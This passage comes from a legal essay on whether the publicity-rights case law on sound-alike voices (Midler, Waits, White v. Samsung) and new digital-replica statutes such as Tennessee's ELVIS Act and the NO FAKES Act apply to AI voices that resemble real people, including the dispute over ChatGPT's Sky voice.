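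Nancy Sinatra lost a similar case in 1970. Young & Rubicam, the agency that later imitated Midler, had made tyre commercials for Goodyear using her hit "These Boots Are Made for Walkin'", sung by unknown vocalists. Sinatra argued that the public had come to associate the song and its arrangement with her. But Goodyear had paid the copyright owner to use both. Judge Trask, writing for the Ninth Circuit, ruled that giving Sinatra control over the song and arrangement would clash with federal copyright law. The court doubted that anyone would have recognised her voice in a different song.

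Shirley Booth, who had starred in a television comedy as Hazel, a character from a cartoon by Ted Key, also lost. Colgate-Palmolive licensed the character from Key for detergent commercials and had another actress provide the voice, according to Hoffman's case summary, *Booth v. Colgate-Palmolive Co*. Booth sought $4 million for unfair competition and defamation in the Southern District of New York (*Booth v. Colgate-Palmolive Company*, 1973). Like the court in *Sinatra*, the judge thought that federal law left imitators free. A later New York decision followed Booth's case, according to LexPlug's *Maxwell v. N.W. Ayer, Inc*. The court found no claim for imitating a voice under either common law or the state's privacy statute, which did not yet mention voices.

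In *Midler*, Noonan distinguished *Sinatra* because Midler claimed no control over the song. He thought *Lahr* was closer but didn't adopt its theory, because Midler made no television commercials and a few one-minute spots could not have taken her market. He therefore based her claim on identity instead of competition. Four years later, Frito-Lay argued that *Sinatra* and *Booth* had been correctly decided. The Ninth Circuit replied that both depended on a sweeping view of federal power over state law that the Supreme Court had since abandoned. In 1977 the Supreme Court had accepted a state right of publicity as compatible with federal copyright law.

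*Lahr* may still help voice actors, because a speech model can read any number of audiobooks in one voice, which could flood a narrator's market. Ford's commercials never threatened Midler's market in that way. But the *Lahr* court ruled only that the complaint could go forward, and Lahr was a star with an unusual delivery.

### When copyright law displaces the claim

In the Ninth Circuit, copyright law displaces a state claim only if two things are true. The claim must concern the kind of thing copyright covers, such as a sound recording, and the right the plaintiff asserts must be equivalent to one of the copyright owner's rights, such as the right to make copies.

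Midler's and Waits's claims passed the first part of the test because copyright does not cover voices. The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Debra Laws v. Sony Music Entertainment, Inc.* (2006). Laws had recorded the song "Very Special" in 1981 under a contract that gave her label the copyright in the recording. Two decades later, the label's agent licensed a sample to Sony, which used about ten seconds of it at the start of Jennifer Lopez's number-one song "All I Have" and repeated shorter pieces in the background of the rest. Nobody had asked Laws or paid her, and she sued for the misuse of her name and voice under the common law and section 3344.

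The court held that copyright law displaced both claims. Sony had used Laws's actual recording, with the copyright owner's permission, rather than imitating her, and her complaint was that it had reproduced the recording without asking her. Laws argued that section 3344, unlike copyright law, requires a commercial purpose, but the court replied that this did not change the nature of her complaint. If she could sue, almost any licensed use of a recording would give the original performer a claim, and a licence from the copyright owner would be worth little. If the label had broken a promise to consult her, her remedy was to sue it for breach of contract.

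But recorded material does not always defeat the claim. In a 2001 case, the retailer Abercrombie & Fitch had bought a photograph of surfers from the photographer, printed it in a clothing catalogue with their names, and sold shirts like the ones they were wearing. The surfers' claims survived because they objected to the use of their identities to sell clothes, not to the publication of the photograph. Sony, by contrast, had kept Laws's recording out of its promotional material, and the court mentioned this when it ruled against her.

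Most AI voices fall on the *Midler* side of this line because the model generates new audio. In a July 2026 order in Greene's case, a Northern District of California judge ruled that his claims fell outside copyright because they concerned how Google's product sounds, and that *Midler* is not limited to human imitators. Google had argued that Greene was complaining about the copying of his broadcasts. In *Plaintiff David L. Greene's Motion to Remand* (2026), his lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner pointed out that Google had publicly attributed the voice to a paid actor. Saying that it recorded an actor helps a developer show that it did not copy the plaintiff, but makes it harder to portray the case as a dispute over the plaintiff's recordings.

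*Laws* could matter when a model replays a memorised recording, as an early version of Moshi did with a segment that recurred in its training data. The output then contains the original performance, so the speaker's complaint starts to look like a copying claim. If a narrator's publisher owns the recordings, the publisher could sue for copying but she could not. She might therefore have a weaker claim of her own against an exact copy of her performance than against an imitation.

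### The case for treating a machine like a mimic

The best argument for relying on these precedents is that the wrong in *Midler* was using a singer's identity to sell cars without paying her, and the singer is no better off if the agency uses a computer to imitate her voice. Judges have also extended this area of law before without help from a legislature, from a driver's face to the markings on his car, then to a voice, and later, in *White v. Samsung*, to a robot dressed to resemble Vanna White.

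The claim also carries serious remedies, even without a statute written for the purpose. Waits recovered his fee, a larger sum for injury to his feelings, and punitive damages. Jurors can decide whether a voice is recognisable by listening to it with help from experts, as they did in his case. It would take years of litigation to learn as much about what a new statute means.

The argument that the sound-alike cases cover machines is persuasive for deliberate imitation in California. It is weaker in states such as New York that have no common-law right of publicity. Even in California, its strength depends on the facts a plaintiff must prove.

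### What a plaintiff must prove

*Midler* and *Waits* add requirements for claims about imitated voices to the usual elements of a publicity claim. The table applies the combined list to a commercial that uses a clone of a famous singer's voice and to an AI assistant whose standard voice happens to sound like someone.

| Requirement | Cloned singer in a commercial | Assistant's default voice |
|---|---|---|
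| The voice is distinctive | Usually easy to show | Harder if the voice is pleasant but ordinary |
| The voice is widely known | Yes | Only if it resembles a well-known person's |
| The defendant imitated it deliberately | Yes, since someone supplied her recordings | Depends on how the voice came about |
| The defendant did so to sell a product | Yes | Arguable, since the voice is part of the product |
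| The plaintiff did not consent | Yes | Yes, even if a hired actor did |
| The plaintiff suffered harm | At least the fee she would have charged | Possible, but hard to value for an unknown person |

The commercial resembles the one in *Waits*, except that software imitates the singer instead of Stephen Carter. If anything, her case is easier to prove than Midler's, because a cloning service may have kept the uploaded recording and the customer's name, whereas Midler's lawyers had to establish what an agency had said to a backing singer. She could add a claim under section 3344, for which she would also have to prove that the use was knowing and directly connected to a commercial purpose, but this should not be difficult when the clone is advertising a product. The existing cases are enough for her, provided she can find the advertiser and sue it in a state that recognises the claim.

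The default voice fits these cases less well, starting with the requirement that the imitated voice be widely known. A film star's voice would meet it. It should not matter much that the star is an actor and not a singer, since Noonan's own example was a friend's voice on the telephone. An audiobook narrator's voice is a harder case. The jury instruction in *Waits* concerned how many people know the voice and did not address whether they know the name, so a narrator with a million listeners could argue that her voice is widely known even though few of them could name her. She would have a better chance than with a false endorsement claim, but she would still have to show that listeners connect the voice with one particular person. A narrator with a small following would probably fail, as would nearly all the users whose voices a conversational model might pick up by accident.

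A plaintiff would have more trouble proving that the imitation was deliberate. Noonan inferred what the agency wanted from the fact that it asked Midler first and hired someone to sound like her after she refused. But OpenAI says it cast the actress who voiced Sky before it approached Johansson. If that is right, the approach is much weaker evidence of why OpenAI chose the actress, and a plaintiff would need other evidence, such as the casting notes.

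On an ordinary reading, a voice is not a deliberate imitation if the developer did not aim for the resemblance. This covers a voice the model invented, a speaker it memorised, and a voice it drifted into during a conversation. Neither court had to decide whether a company begins to imitate deliberately when it learns of a resemblance after release and keeps the voice anyway. Frito-Lay and its agency knew whom Carter was imitating before anyone heard the commercial.

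The requirement that the imitation help to sell a product is the easiest of the three to extend to machines. Although an assistant's voice is not an advertisement, a company that charges for the assistant is selling the voice as part of the product, and may show it off at the launch. OpenAI's offer to Johansson suggests that a famous voice is worth money in this market too. The company might raise a free speech defence. Noonan accepted that the First Amendment protects uses of a person's identity whose purpose is "informative or cultural", and much of what an assistant does is inform people. But the information would be the same in another voice, so this defence looks weak for a voice chosen because it sounds like a star's, though it would be stronger for a character in a satire.

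Users also know that they are talking to a machine. The strict jury instruction in *Waits* required listeners to have believed that the real person was performing. Under that instruction, a plaintiff might have to show that users thought she had recorded or licensed the voice. The Ninth Circuit never endorsed the instruction, so another judge could leave it out.

A plaintiff whose case doesn't fit the *Midler* rule could argue that the rule was never meant to be complete. The court said what was enough for Midler to win and did not rule on other imitations. In *Waits*, the Ninth Circuit described the right more broadly, without mentioning intent, as protection against imitating a celebrity's voice for commercial purposes without consent. But the court also treated deliberate imitation as an element of the tort, and the jury had found that the imitation was deliberate. Someone whose voice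 an AI matched by accident would therefore be asking a court to extend these cases. *Midler* and *Waits* are federal courts' readings of California law, so the state's own courts, where Greene's claims are now proceeding, are free to extend them or refuse to.

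## The argument that an unintended resemblance should be lawful

California's courts may refuse to extend *Midler* and *Waits* to accidental resemblances, and there are respectable reasons to refuse. If a film star could forbid every commercial voice that sounds like hers, she could stop people who naturally sound like her from doing voice work. The dispute over ChatGPT's Sky voice is a good test because, by OpenAI's account, the actor behind it was such a person.

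### The dispute over Sky

According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), the company's casting directors issued a call for actors on May 10, 2023, a year before the dispute, and received more than 400 submissions within a week. They picked 14 actors and presented their favourites among them to OpenAI, which chose five. The five recorded their voices in San Francisco in June and July.

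On September 11, according to the same timeline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Scarlett Johansson about becoming a sixth voice. She declined a week later, and on September 25 the company released its five existing voices, including Sky. Altman approached her again on May 10, 2024, three days before OpenAI demonstrated its new model, GPT-4o. Around the time of the demonstration, he also posted the single word "her" on X.

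Johansson's account differs in places. In her statement, which Quartz printed in full, she said Altman wanted her to voice the ChatGPT system itself and told her that people would find her voice comforting. She said she was "shocked, angered and in disbelief" at a voice that her closest friends could not tell from her own, and she took Altman's post as a hint that the similarity was intentional. She said OpenAI "reluctantly agreed" to take the voice down after her lawyers wrote two letters asking how the company had made it. OpenAI says it paused Sky on May 19 out of respect for her concerns. Altman stood by the company's denial but apologised for communicating badly.

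OpenAI hired the actress behind Sky months before Altman contacted Johansson, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, which draws on documents, recordings and interviews with people involved in the casting. The article also reports that the actress's natural voice in an early test sounded identical to Sky. The casting flier asked for nonunion actors with warm, engaging and charismatic voices and did not mention Johansson. The actress's agent said OpenAI never mentioned Johansson or *Her* to the actress. The actress, who stayed anonymous, said that the backlash at times "feels personal being that it's just my natural voice" and that people who knew her well had never compared her to Johansson.

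This makes it very unlikely that OpenAI built Sky from Johansson's recordings, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI preferred this actress to the others. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, told the Post that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had made the decision alone, and that Altman was travelling for much of the casting. Murati told NPR that she'd had to go and listen to Johansson's voice (*Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice*, 2024). If both are right, the resemblance was probably a coincidence. But Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told the Post that OpenAI would have to explain why Altman went back to Johansson days before the launch if nobody had wanted her voice. The first approach also casts some doubt on a coincidence, since OpenAI released Sky only a week or so after Johansson declined.

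No court has ruled on these issues. Johansson has not yet sued, according to *Can someone own a voice?*, an explainer from the free speech group the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE). Sky was still unavailable in November 2025, when von Keitz's *Can celebrities lose the right to their voice?* described the issues as still in dispute.

Commentators predicted opposite results, some for poor reasons. According to Above the Law (2024), there was "not much of a case" if OpenAI had used none of Johansson's audio, but Ford used none of Midler's and lost. A professor interviewed by Georgetown University saw no strong legal argument for OpenAI because it had negotiated with Johansson before creating the voice, but that order is wrong if the Post's records are right. Fordham IPLJ's *Scarlett Johansson's Fight Against OpenAI* (2024) questions whether she had any right to assert,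 since she is an actress and not a personal assistant, and only 14 of her 79 screen credits are for voice work. This is also unpersuasive, because Midler didn't make commercials and the racing driver in the case Noonan relied on didn't sell cigarettes.

### Work for people who sound like a star

OpenAI says it pays its voice actors above top market rates for as long as it uses their voices, so withdrawing Sky would end payments to the actress who voiced it unless the company agreed to continue them. Other companies might also hesitate to hire her for fear that Johansson or another actress would object. An acoustic analysis commissioned by NPR found a striking resemblance to Johansson, but Fordham IPLJ notes that Sky also showed similarities to Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell, sometimes stronger than those to Johansson.

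Judge Alex Kozinski raised the same problem in a footnote to his dissent in the Ninth Circuit's *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.* (1993). Critics often compared the young actor Christian Slater to Jack Nicholson. Of the 54 news stories Kozinski found about Slater, 26 discussed the resemblance, including his eyebrows, his sneers and his "sing-song voice". Kozinski asked whether Nicholson could sue if Slater appeared in a commercial. He feared that employers would avoid newcomers who reminded people of someone famous.

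The judge in *Lehrman v. Lovo*, the voice-cloning case in New York, had a similar worry about the actors' trademark claim. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet explains in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* that the claim failed because the actors sold their voices as a service and had not shown that their voices also worked as brands. Otherwise, the judge reasoned, they could threaten a new voice actor "whose voice happens to sound highly similar" to one of theirs. But the judge let their publicity claims proceed, so courts can evidently let actors sue over clones of their voices without letting them sue people who happen to sound like them. Lovo had allegedly paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400 for recordings, promised to use them only internally, and then sold clones of their voices.

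The *Midler* rule already makes some of this distinction, because an actress speaking naturally is not deliberately imitating anyone. If courts extended the rule to careless developers, they could still make an exception for a real person's natural voice. But the exception should not cover a company that chose an actress for her resemblance to a star, even if the actress herself is blameless. Otherwise, a company that wanted the star's voice could go through 400 auditions and hire whoever sounded most like her, without ever mentioning the star.

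This argument has a bigger weakness when applied to AI, because it depends on there being a human sound-alike. If a model invents a voice, reproduces one it memorised or drifts into one during a conversation, banning the use of that voice puts no other actor out of work. Defenders of the developer have a different and fairly good argument, which is that any voice it releases will resemble somebody's. If each of the few hundred Americans who might sound like an invented voice could sue over it, no voice would be safe to release. That is a good reason not to hold a developer liable for a resemblance it had no practical way of discovering, but a much weaker reason to let it keep using the voice after one of those people has complained to the developer.

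### Voice, style and manner

A voice depends partly on anatomy, but people learn accents, pacing and a warm or flirtatious manner from one another. An exclusive right in any of these learned traits would take something from everyone who already speaks that way, which for an accent could be most of a region. The court in *Waits* left singing style unprotected for a similar reason, and Kozinski cited the case for that point in *White*. He also compared the issue to copyright, which protects a particular book but not the idea behind it, and asked where we would be if Charles Lindbergh had owned "the concept of a heroic solo aviator".

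A friendly AI companion with a woman's voice is an idea in that sense, and Johansson did not come to own it by voicing one in *Her*. Kozinski also doubted that White should control a persona that a writer, director or producer might have created. Samantha, the assistant in *Her*, was Spike Jonze's character, so some of what people recognised in Sky may have been his work.

The timing of the dispute suggests that the voice's manner mattered. Sky had been in ChatGPT for almost eight months before the dispute, which followed a demonstration of a more expressive model. NPR described the assistant's tone in the demonstration as knowing and flirtatious. The natural voice of Sky's actress had presumably not changed since September, but her performance had, and Altman's post had directed people's attention to the film. To the extent that listeners recognised Samantha's manner, Johansson had no claim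 to it under *Waits*.

But a similar style doesn't excuse a similar voice, and software that clones someone usually copies both. Lovo advertised that its system fully learned speakers' "tone, accent, and even mannerisms", according to Tushnet. A court can let anyone imitate an accent or mannerisms and still ask whether the voice is recognisable, as the judge in *Waits* told the jury to do. Some cases will be hard to classify because a speaker can be breathy by nature or by choice. Jang thought Sky sounded nothing like Johansson but accepted that both voices were breathy and husky.

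If a voice resembles a person's only in style, the company can keep using it even after that person complains, because it has taken nothing that belongs to them.

### White v. Samsung

The free speech argument comes mainly from a case that did not involve voices. Samsung ran a series of magazine advertisements set in the twenty-first century, joking that its products would still be in use then. One, for a video recorder, showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside the game board from *Wheel of Fortune*, captioned "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D." The advertising agency had chosen the outfit to resemble that of Vanna White, the show's hostess, and the defendants called the advertisement the "Vanna White" ad. They paid the other celebrities in the series but did not pay White or ask her permission.

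In *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit majority agreed with Samsung that a robot with mechanical features was not White's "likeness" under section 3344. But it held that the common-law right protects a person's identity, however the advertiser evokes it. The court said that a law listing nine forbidden methods would only challenge "the clever advertising strategist to come up with the tenth". It imagined a bald robot in a red basketball uniform numbered 23, dunking with its tongue out, which any sports fan would take for Michael Jordan. Samsung argued that its advertisement was a parody. The court replied that the joke was secondary to the message "buy Samsung VCRs", and sent the case to a jury.

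Samsung asked for a rehearing, and in 1993 the court refused. Kozinski dissented, joined by two colleagues. He wrote that the majority had made it a tort "for advertisers to remind the public of a celebrity". He argued that nobody would have thought of White without the game board, so she now had an exclusive right in what she did for a living, and that this new right lacked copyright law's exceptions for fair use and parody. Anyone who made an advertisement would risk reminding some of the public of a person the advertiser "has never heard of". Kozinski wrote that if a character in a commercial made in Florida reminded viewers in Reno of their favourite local news anchor, and the anchor lived in California, the advertiser would have to pay.

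The Reno example is very close to an accidental AI resemblance, and it helps a developer more than anything else in the dissent. But Kozinski was objecting to a right in "identity", which he contrasted with "well-defined, limited characteristics" including name, likeness and voice. A speech model that sounds exactly like a narrator has reproduced one of those characteristics. In a footnote reprinted in Beebe's *Trademark Law* (2016), he also called it "crystal clear" that unintentional appropriation can violate California's common-law right. That is hard to reconcile with the deliberate imitation required in *Midler*, and someone whose voice an AI matched by chance could quote the footnote against a developer.

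The majority answered the fear of overreach by saying that if Samsung had really used a "generic" game-show hostess, as it claimed, the advertisement would have violated nobody's rights. By the same reasoning, an assistant's voice that listeners find merely pleasant should be lawful. This reasoning gives less protection to a developer whose assistant's voice strikes many listeners as one particular person's, because such a voice isn't generic even if the developer meant it to be.

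### What the First Amendment protects

Kozinski wanted courts to weigh free speech more heavily, and in 2001 the California Supreme Court gave them a way to do so. In *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup*, the owner of the Three Stooges' publicity rights sued an artist who sold lithographs and T-shirts of his drawing of the comedians. The court said that the right of publicity may often prevail over an advertisement, which has weaker First Amendment protection, but that a drawing is expression even when the artist sells it. It also said that the right protects only the economic value of fame, because it must not become a power to censor unflattering portrayals.

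The court then asked whether the work was transformative, meaning that it added enough of the artist's own expression to become more than a likeness. It distinguished using a celebrity as raw material for something new from making the celebrity "the very sum and substance of the work". Andy Warhol's silkscreens of Marilyn Monroe might qualify as transformative because they comment on celebrity. Saderup's skilful but conventional portrait did not qualify, and he lost. For close cases, the court added a second test: whether the work's value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame. If not, there is generally no claim.

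An AI voice does poorly on the first part of the test. FIRE mostly explains how Johansson could win, though it might have been expected to side with the speaker. If a court found that Sky sounded like her, OpenAI would struggle to show that it had transformed her voice. OpenAI could point out that Sky says things Johansson never said, but FIRE thinks that is probably not enough. FIRE cites a federal appeals decision about a football video game in which users could make the quarterbacks do things no real quarterback would, but the players still looked like themselves. FIRE thinks OpenAI would have a better defence in arguing that people value Sky for the service it provides and would value it just as much in another voice.

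That defence is strongest when the resemblance is accidental. If a model happens to sound like an obscure narrator, her fame adds nothing to its sales, and under *Comedy III* she would generally have no claim. That result seems too generous to developers if the model memorised her voice from her audiobooks, because she loses narration work that the model can now do in her place. The court discussed a case more like hers, in which a television station broadcast a human cannonball's whole act and the US Supreme Court let him sue. The Supreme Court objected to the taking of "the very activity by which the entertainer acquired his reputation". However, the station had filmed his actual performance, so a narrator would still have to persuade a court that a new recording in her voice is comparable.

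Courts elsewhere use other tests. According to FIRE, the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, asks whether the main purpose was to exploit the person's commercial value, while the Fifth and Sixth Circuits ask whether the likeness is artistically relevant to the work. A developer that wasn't trying to exploit anyone should do well under the Eighth Circuit's test, but a company that sells an assistant nationwide may be sued elsewhere.

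Several of the best-known critics of broad publicity rights argue for something narrower than freedom for accidental sound-alikes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes the NO FAKES Act, which a critic quoted by Reason expects to produce "overbroad replica filters". A filter that matches voices could remove an actress's own recordings because she naturally sounds like someone else. Jennifer Rothman, in *House's Draft AI Bill Risks Loss of Control*, is mainly concerned with who holds the right. She argues that letting record labels sue over their artists' voices serves the labels more than the performers. A label might then sue an unknown singer who sounds like a star, even if the star had no objection to her. Tushnet goes furthest in limiting the right itself, at least in New York, where she reads the cases as covering advertising and similar uses but not the product. On that reading,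 a company could sell a sound-alike assistant as long as it kept the voice out of its advertisements, even if it had copied the voice on purpose.

### After someone complains

A company can usually choose another voice once it learns of a resemblance, which weakens most of the arguments for allowing the resemblance to continue. Kozinski's advertiser had never heard of the news anchor in Reno, but could no longer claim ignorance after the anchor wrote to it. The free speech argument is also weaker, because an assistant can give the same answers in another voice. OpenAI paused Sky within four days of starting talks with Johansson's team, and had four other voices at the time. Parody is different, because a satire of a politician fails if nobody recognises the politician, and it should stay lawful even if the politician complains.

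If the model invented the voice, there is little argument for keeping it after a well-founded complaint, because the developer can generate another cheaply and no actor loses a job. The same is true of a fixed voice that the model memorised. Drift is harder to remedy because there may be nothing wrong with the voice the developer chose, and the imitation may be over by the time the user complains. The developer would have to fix the model or block the altered speech, as OpenAI did with its voice filter. That costs more than replacing a voice, but it is still reasonable to expect it of a company that knows its product drifts.

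The argument is strongest for an actor's natural voice. If a letter were enough to make a company liable, any star could end a lesser-known actress's job by sending one. Something like this may have happened with Sky. Johansson's lawyers wrote two letters, OpenAI withdrew the voice, and nobody had to prove whether the resemblance was deliberate. A company with four other voices loses little by giving in, even when the complaint is weak, and most of the harm falls on the actress.

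A complaint about an actor's natural voice should therefore lead the company to check how it chose the actor and to stop exploiting the resemblance, but the complaint alone should not oblige the company to drop her. Under this approach, OpenAI could have kept Sky if its account of the casting is true. Altman's post would still be hard to defend, because by then he had asked Johansson twice and knew she had refused at least once.

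Complaints can also be mistaken. People hear their own voices differently from how others hear them, and a popular assistant might draw complaints from many people who sound only vaguely like it. A developer that had to withdraw a voice after every complaint would be no better off than one that was liable from the day of release, so developers should have to change a voice only when there is some evidence that other people hear the resemblance too.

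## The argument for new statutes on digital replicas

Courts would take years to work out what a company should do when someone complains about a sound-alike voice, because they can rule only on the disputes that reach them. A legislature can set the procedure in advance, including what a complaint must contain and how quickly the company must respond. Performers, record labels and several large technology companies want such laws. Tennessee, California and New York have enacted some since 2024. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that Senator Ted Cruz blocked in September, would create a national right. These laws mostly target deliberate copying, but in June the Senate Judiciary Committee amended the federal bill to include a clause about coincidental resemblance.

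### Why supporters want new laws

Performers want a right that doesn't depend on fame, where they live or whether the copy appears in an advertisement. The Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, supports the federal bill as the first comprehensive national protection against unauthorised AI replicas. Under the bill, if a company cloned an audiobook narrator's voice without permission, she would mainly have to show that the replica is readily identifiable as her voice and that the company knew she had not authorised it.

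Record labels have a different problem, because their copyright in an artist's recordings doesn't let them stop a new song that imitates the artist's voice. Tennessee's statute lets a label sue over such a song if the label has an exclusive contract with the artist, and the federal bill would do the same. In public, the labels talk more about consumers. IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026) quotes Mitch Glazier, head of the RIAA, their trade association, as saying that 92% of consumers worry about the effects of AI deepfakes.

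Technology firms support the bill even though it gives people a new reason to sue them, probably because it also limits their liability. It protects general-purpose tools, and it lets a platform avoid liability by removing material after a valid notice, with no general duty to look for replicas itself. It would also override some future state laws that might be stricter.

### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

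Tennessee's 1984 publicity statute grew out of efforts to protect Elvis Presley's estate and did not cover voices. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), known as the ELVIS Act, extended protection to voices from July 1, 2024. It defines a voice as a sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it contains the person's actual voice or a simulation.

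Tennessee's definition of voice removes the obstacle that Bette Midler met under California's section 3344, where the court held that the voice in the commercial was Ula Hedwig's. Under the Tennessee definition, an advertiser who hires a mimic is probably using the star's voice as well as the mimic's. The definition doesn't mention computers, so it could also apply to human performers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) asked whether people might use the statute against cover bands and celebrity impersonators, and noted that it does not specify how courts should decide whether a voice is identifiable.

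The word "attributable" could matter when an AI voice matches someone by chance. A narrator would argue that the voice is attributable to her if listeners think it is hers. The developer would reply that a sound is attributable to her only if it came from her or from an imitation of her. The narrator's reading seems slightly better, because the legislature wanted the definition to apply whether or not the sound contained her actual voice. But "simulation" normally means a copy of something, which supports the developer's reading.

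The Act creates three claims, as the office of state senator Jack Johnson confirmed in an article on JD Supra. The first is against anyone who knowingly uses a person's voice in advertising or fundraising without consent. The second is against anyone who makes a person's voice available to the public, for any purpose, knowing that the person did not authorise the use. The third is against suppliers of software or other tools whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable person's voice or likeness. The supplier must also know that the person did not authorise making the voice or likeness available.

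The tool claim clearly covers a website that offers only a copy of one singer's voice. It does not cover a general-purpose speech model, because producing any one person's voice is at most a small part of what the model does. Services that clone the voice in an uploaded clip are harder to classify, because everything they produce is some particular person's voice, but their developers did not build them around any particular person.

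Tennessee accepts less than actual knowledge only for newspapers, broadcasters and other media that carry an unlawful advertisement. Before the ELVIS Act, they were liable only if they knew that the use was unauthorised. Now they are also liable if they reasonably should have known.

### California and New York

California enacted two digital replica laws in 2024, one on contracts and one on people who have died. The contract law, AB 2602, is now part of the state's Labor Code. It makes a contract term unenforceable if the term lets a company use a digital replica in place of work the performer would otherwise have done in person, without a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. Such a term is still enforceable if the performer had a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights and the contract states the terms clearly, or if a union contract covers replicas. A term that does include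 a reasonably specific description can bind a performer who had neither a lawyer nor a union contract.

AB 1836 covers dead people whose voices or likenesses had commercial value. Anyone who makes or distributes a digital replica of such a person in a film, sound recording or similar expressive work without the rights holder's consent owes at least $10,000. The law exempts news, satire, parody, documentaries and fleeting uses. Unlike section 3344, which protects the living, it does not require the defendant to have acted knowingly. Under the plain wording, a record company that accidentally released a song in a voice readily identifiable as a dead star's could be liable, though a court might hesitate to hold it so.

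California amended section 3344 in 2025 through SB 683. Since January 2026, a plaintiff has been able to ask the court for an order to stop the use while the case continues, and a defendant must normally comply within two business days. This helps a singer whose clone is spreading online. The legislature left the word "knowingly" in the statute, so the amendment does not help someone win a case over an accidental match.

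New York's law on replica contracts took effect in January 2025 and follows AB 2602 closely, but it counts a simulation as a replica only if a layperson could not readily distinguish it from the real voice or likeness.

Since June 2026, New York has also required people who produce advertisements to disclose conspicuously any synthetic performer that they know the advertisement contains. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. The statute defines a synthetic performer as a computer-made figure that is meant to pass for a human performer but is not recognisable as any identifiable real one. The law exempts audio advertisements, so it does little about voices. If an invented face happens to be recognisable as a real actor, the figure no longer meets the definition and the duty to disclose does not apply. The actor would have to rely on New York's older ban on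 using people's likenesses in advertising.

### What the Copyright Office recommended

State laws differ so much that the Copyright Office proposed a federal law on July 31, 2024. It recommended protecting everyone, famous or not, against people who distribute replicas, but not those who only make them. The right would apply to non-commercial uses too, since a fake recording can ruin a private person's reputation even if no one makes money from it. Online platforms would be liable unless they removed replicas after receiving notice. People could license the right for a limited period, such as five to ten years, but could not sell it outright.

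The Office also recommended leaving artistic style unprotected and letting states give people more protection than the federal law would. To protect free speech, it preferred that courts weigh several factors in each case rather than apply a fixed list of exceptions.

Senators introduced the NO FAKES Act in July 2024, on the day the Copyright Office published its report on digital replicas. The bill did not pass, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025 and 2026. According to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, the latest version is the bill's fourth appearance in about three years, including a 2023 discussion draft. As the Office recommended, the bill protects everyone, makes liability depend on knowledge, provides for the takedown of unauthorized replicas, and bars people from selling their replica rights outright. It departs from the Office's advice by listing specific exceptions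 and overriding some state laws.

### The NO FAKES Act: replicas and coincidence

The current text is the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as the Judiciary Committee amended it. Under its definition, a digital replica is a new and "highly realistic" representation made by computer, and the voice or visual likeness in it must be readily identifiable as a particular person's. The replica must appear in a recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission in which the person did not perform, or in which someone has fundamentally altered the person's performance. The word "transmission" probably covers an AI assistant's live speech. The definition does not cover human impersonators or a sample licensed by the copyright holder, like the one in Debra Laws's case against Sony.

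Under the committee's new clause, nobody is liable for distributing a replica if the resemblance is "purely coincidental" and the real person either has not achieved public recognition or has a voice with no commercial value. The version of the bill introduced in May did not include this clause. The clause confirms that an accidental match can be a digital replica, since otherwise it would not need an exemption.

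The clause gives the least protection to little-known people, including those who earn their living with their voices. An audiobook narrator's voice has commercial value because publishers pay for it. But a developer needs to show only one of the two conditions and could rely on her lack of public recognition. The bill doesn't define "public recognition", so it is unclear whether people must know who she is or only know her voice. The clause refers to whether the "individual" has achieved recognition, which suggests that knowing the voice may not be enough.

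The bill's exemption covers only "purely" coincidental resemblance. A voice that a developer generated at random could qualify, provided that the model had not learned it from the person's recordings. If the model memorised a narrator's voice from her audiobooks, the resemblance is not purely coincidental. The bill does not specify who must prove how a resemblance arose. A disclaimer that any resemblance is accidental does not count as evidence, so a developer would need records of how it made the voice, such as the random values it used.

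### Knowledge and tools under the bill

The knowledge requirement would protect most developers before anyone complained. An assistant like ChatGPT is not mainly a place for users to upload material, so its developer would be liable for the assistant's standard voice only if it actually knew that the voice was an unauthorised replica, or wilfully avoided knowing. The developer would also escape liability if it withdrew the voice as soon as feasible after finding out, unless it had registered the assistant with the Copyright Office as an online service.

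If OpenAI's account of Sky is right, it would have owed Scarlett Johansson nothing under the bill for the months before she complained. Its liability would be less clear if it had kept using the voice after that. A company that receives a lawyer's letter learns that someone objects, but not that the objection is correct, and OpenAI could have pointed out that the voice belonged to an actress who had consented. The bill does not address a voice that is readily identifiable as two people's when only one of them has authorised it.

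The bill's rule for tools is narrow. A company is liable for offering a product if it designed the product primarily to make unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people, if the product has little other commercial use, or if the company markets it for that purpose. General-purpose speech models and most cloning services that work on any voice meet none of these conditions. A service could still meet the last one by advertising that customers can sound like a named singer who has not agreed.

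The bill protects products outside this rule from liability for distributing replicas "by virtue of" being offered to the public. This appears mainly to protect a toolmaker when a customer uses the tool to clone someone. But a developer could argue that its assistant is also a service offered to the public, so it can't be liable when the assistant itself speaks in someone's voice. That reading would protect many companies that choose an unlawful voice for their own products. A court could reject it by treating transmitting the speech and offering the service as separate acts. Congress could easily write that distinction into the bill.

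### Notice and takedown

A platform that hosts user uploads becomes liable only after it receives a valid notice or a court order, or deliberately avoids receiving one. The notice must identify the person and the material, and state that the sender believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised and no exception applies. The platform must then remove the material as soon as feasible and tell the uploader. Platforms devoted mainly to user uploads must also remove later uploads of the same file, which they find by comparing digital fingerprints.

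An uploader who thinks the notice is wrong can send a counter-notice. The platform may then restore the material after at least 14 days, unless the person who complained sues in the meantime.

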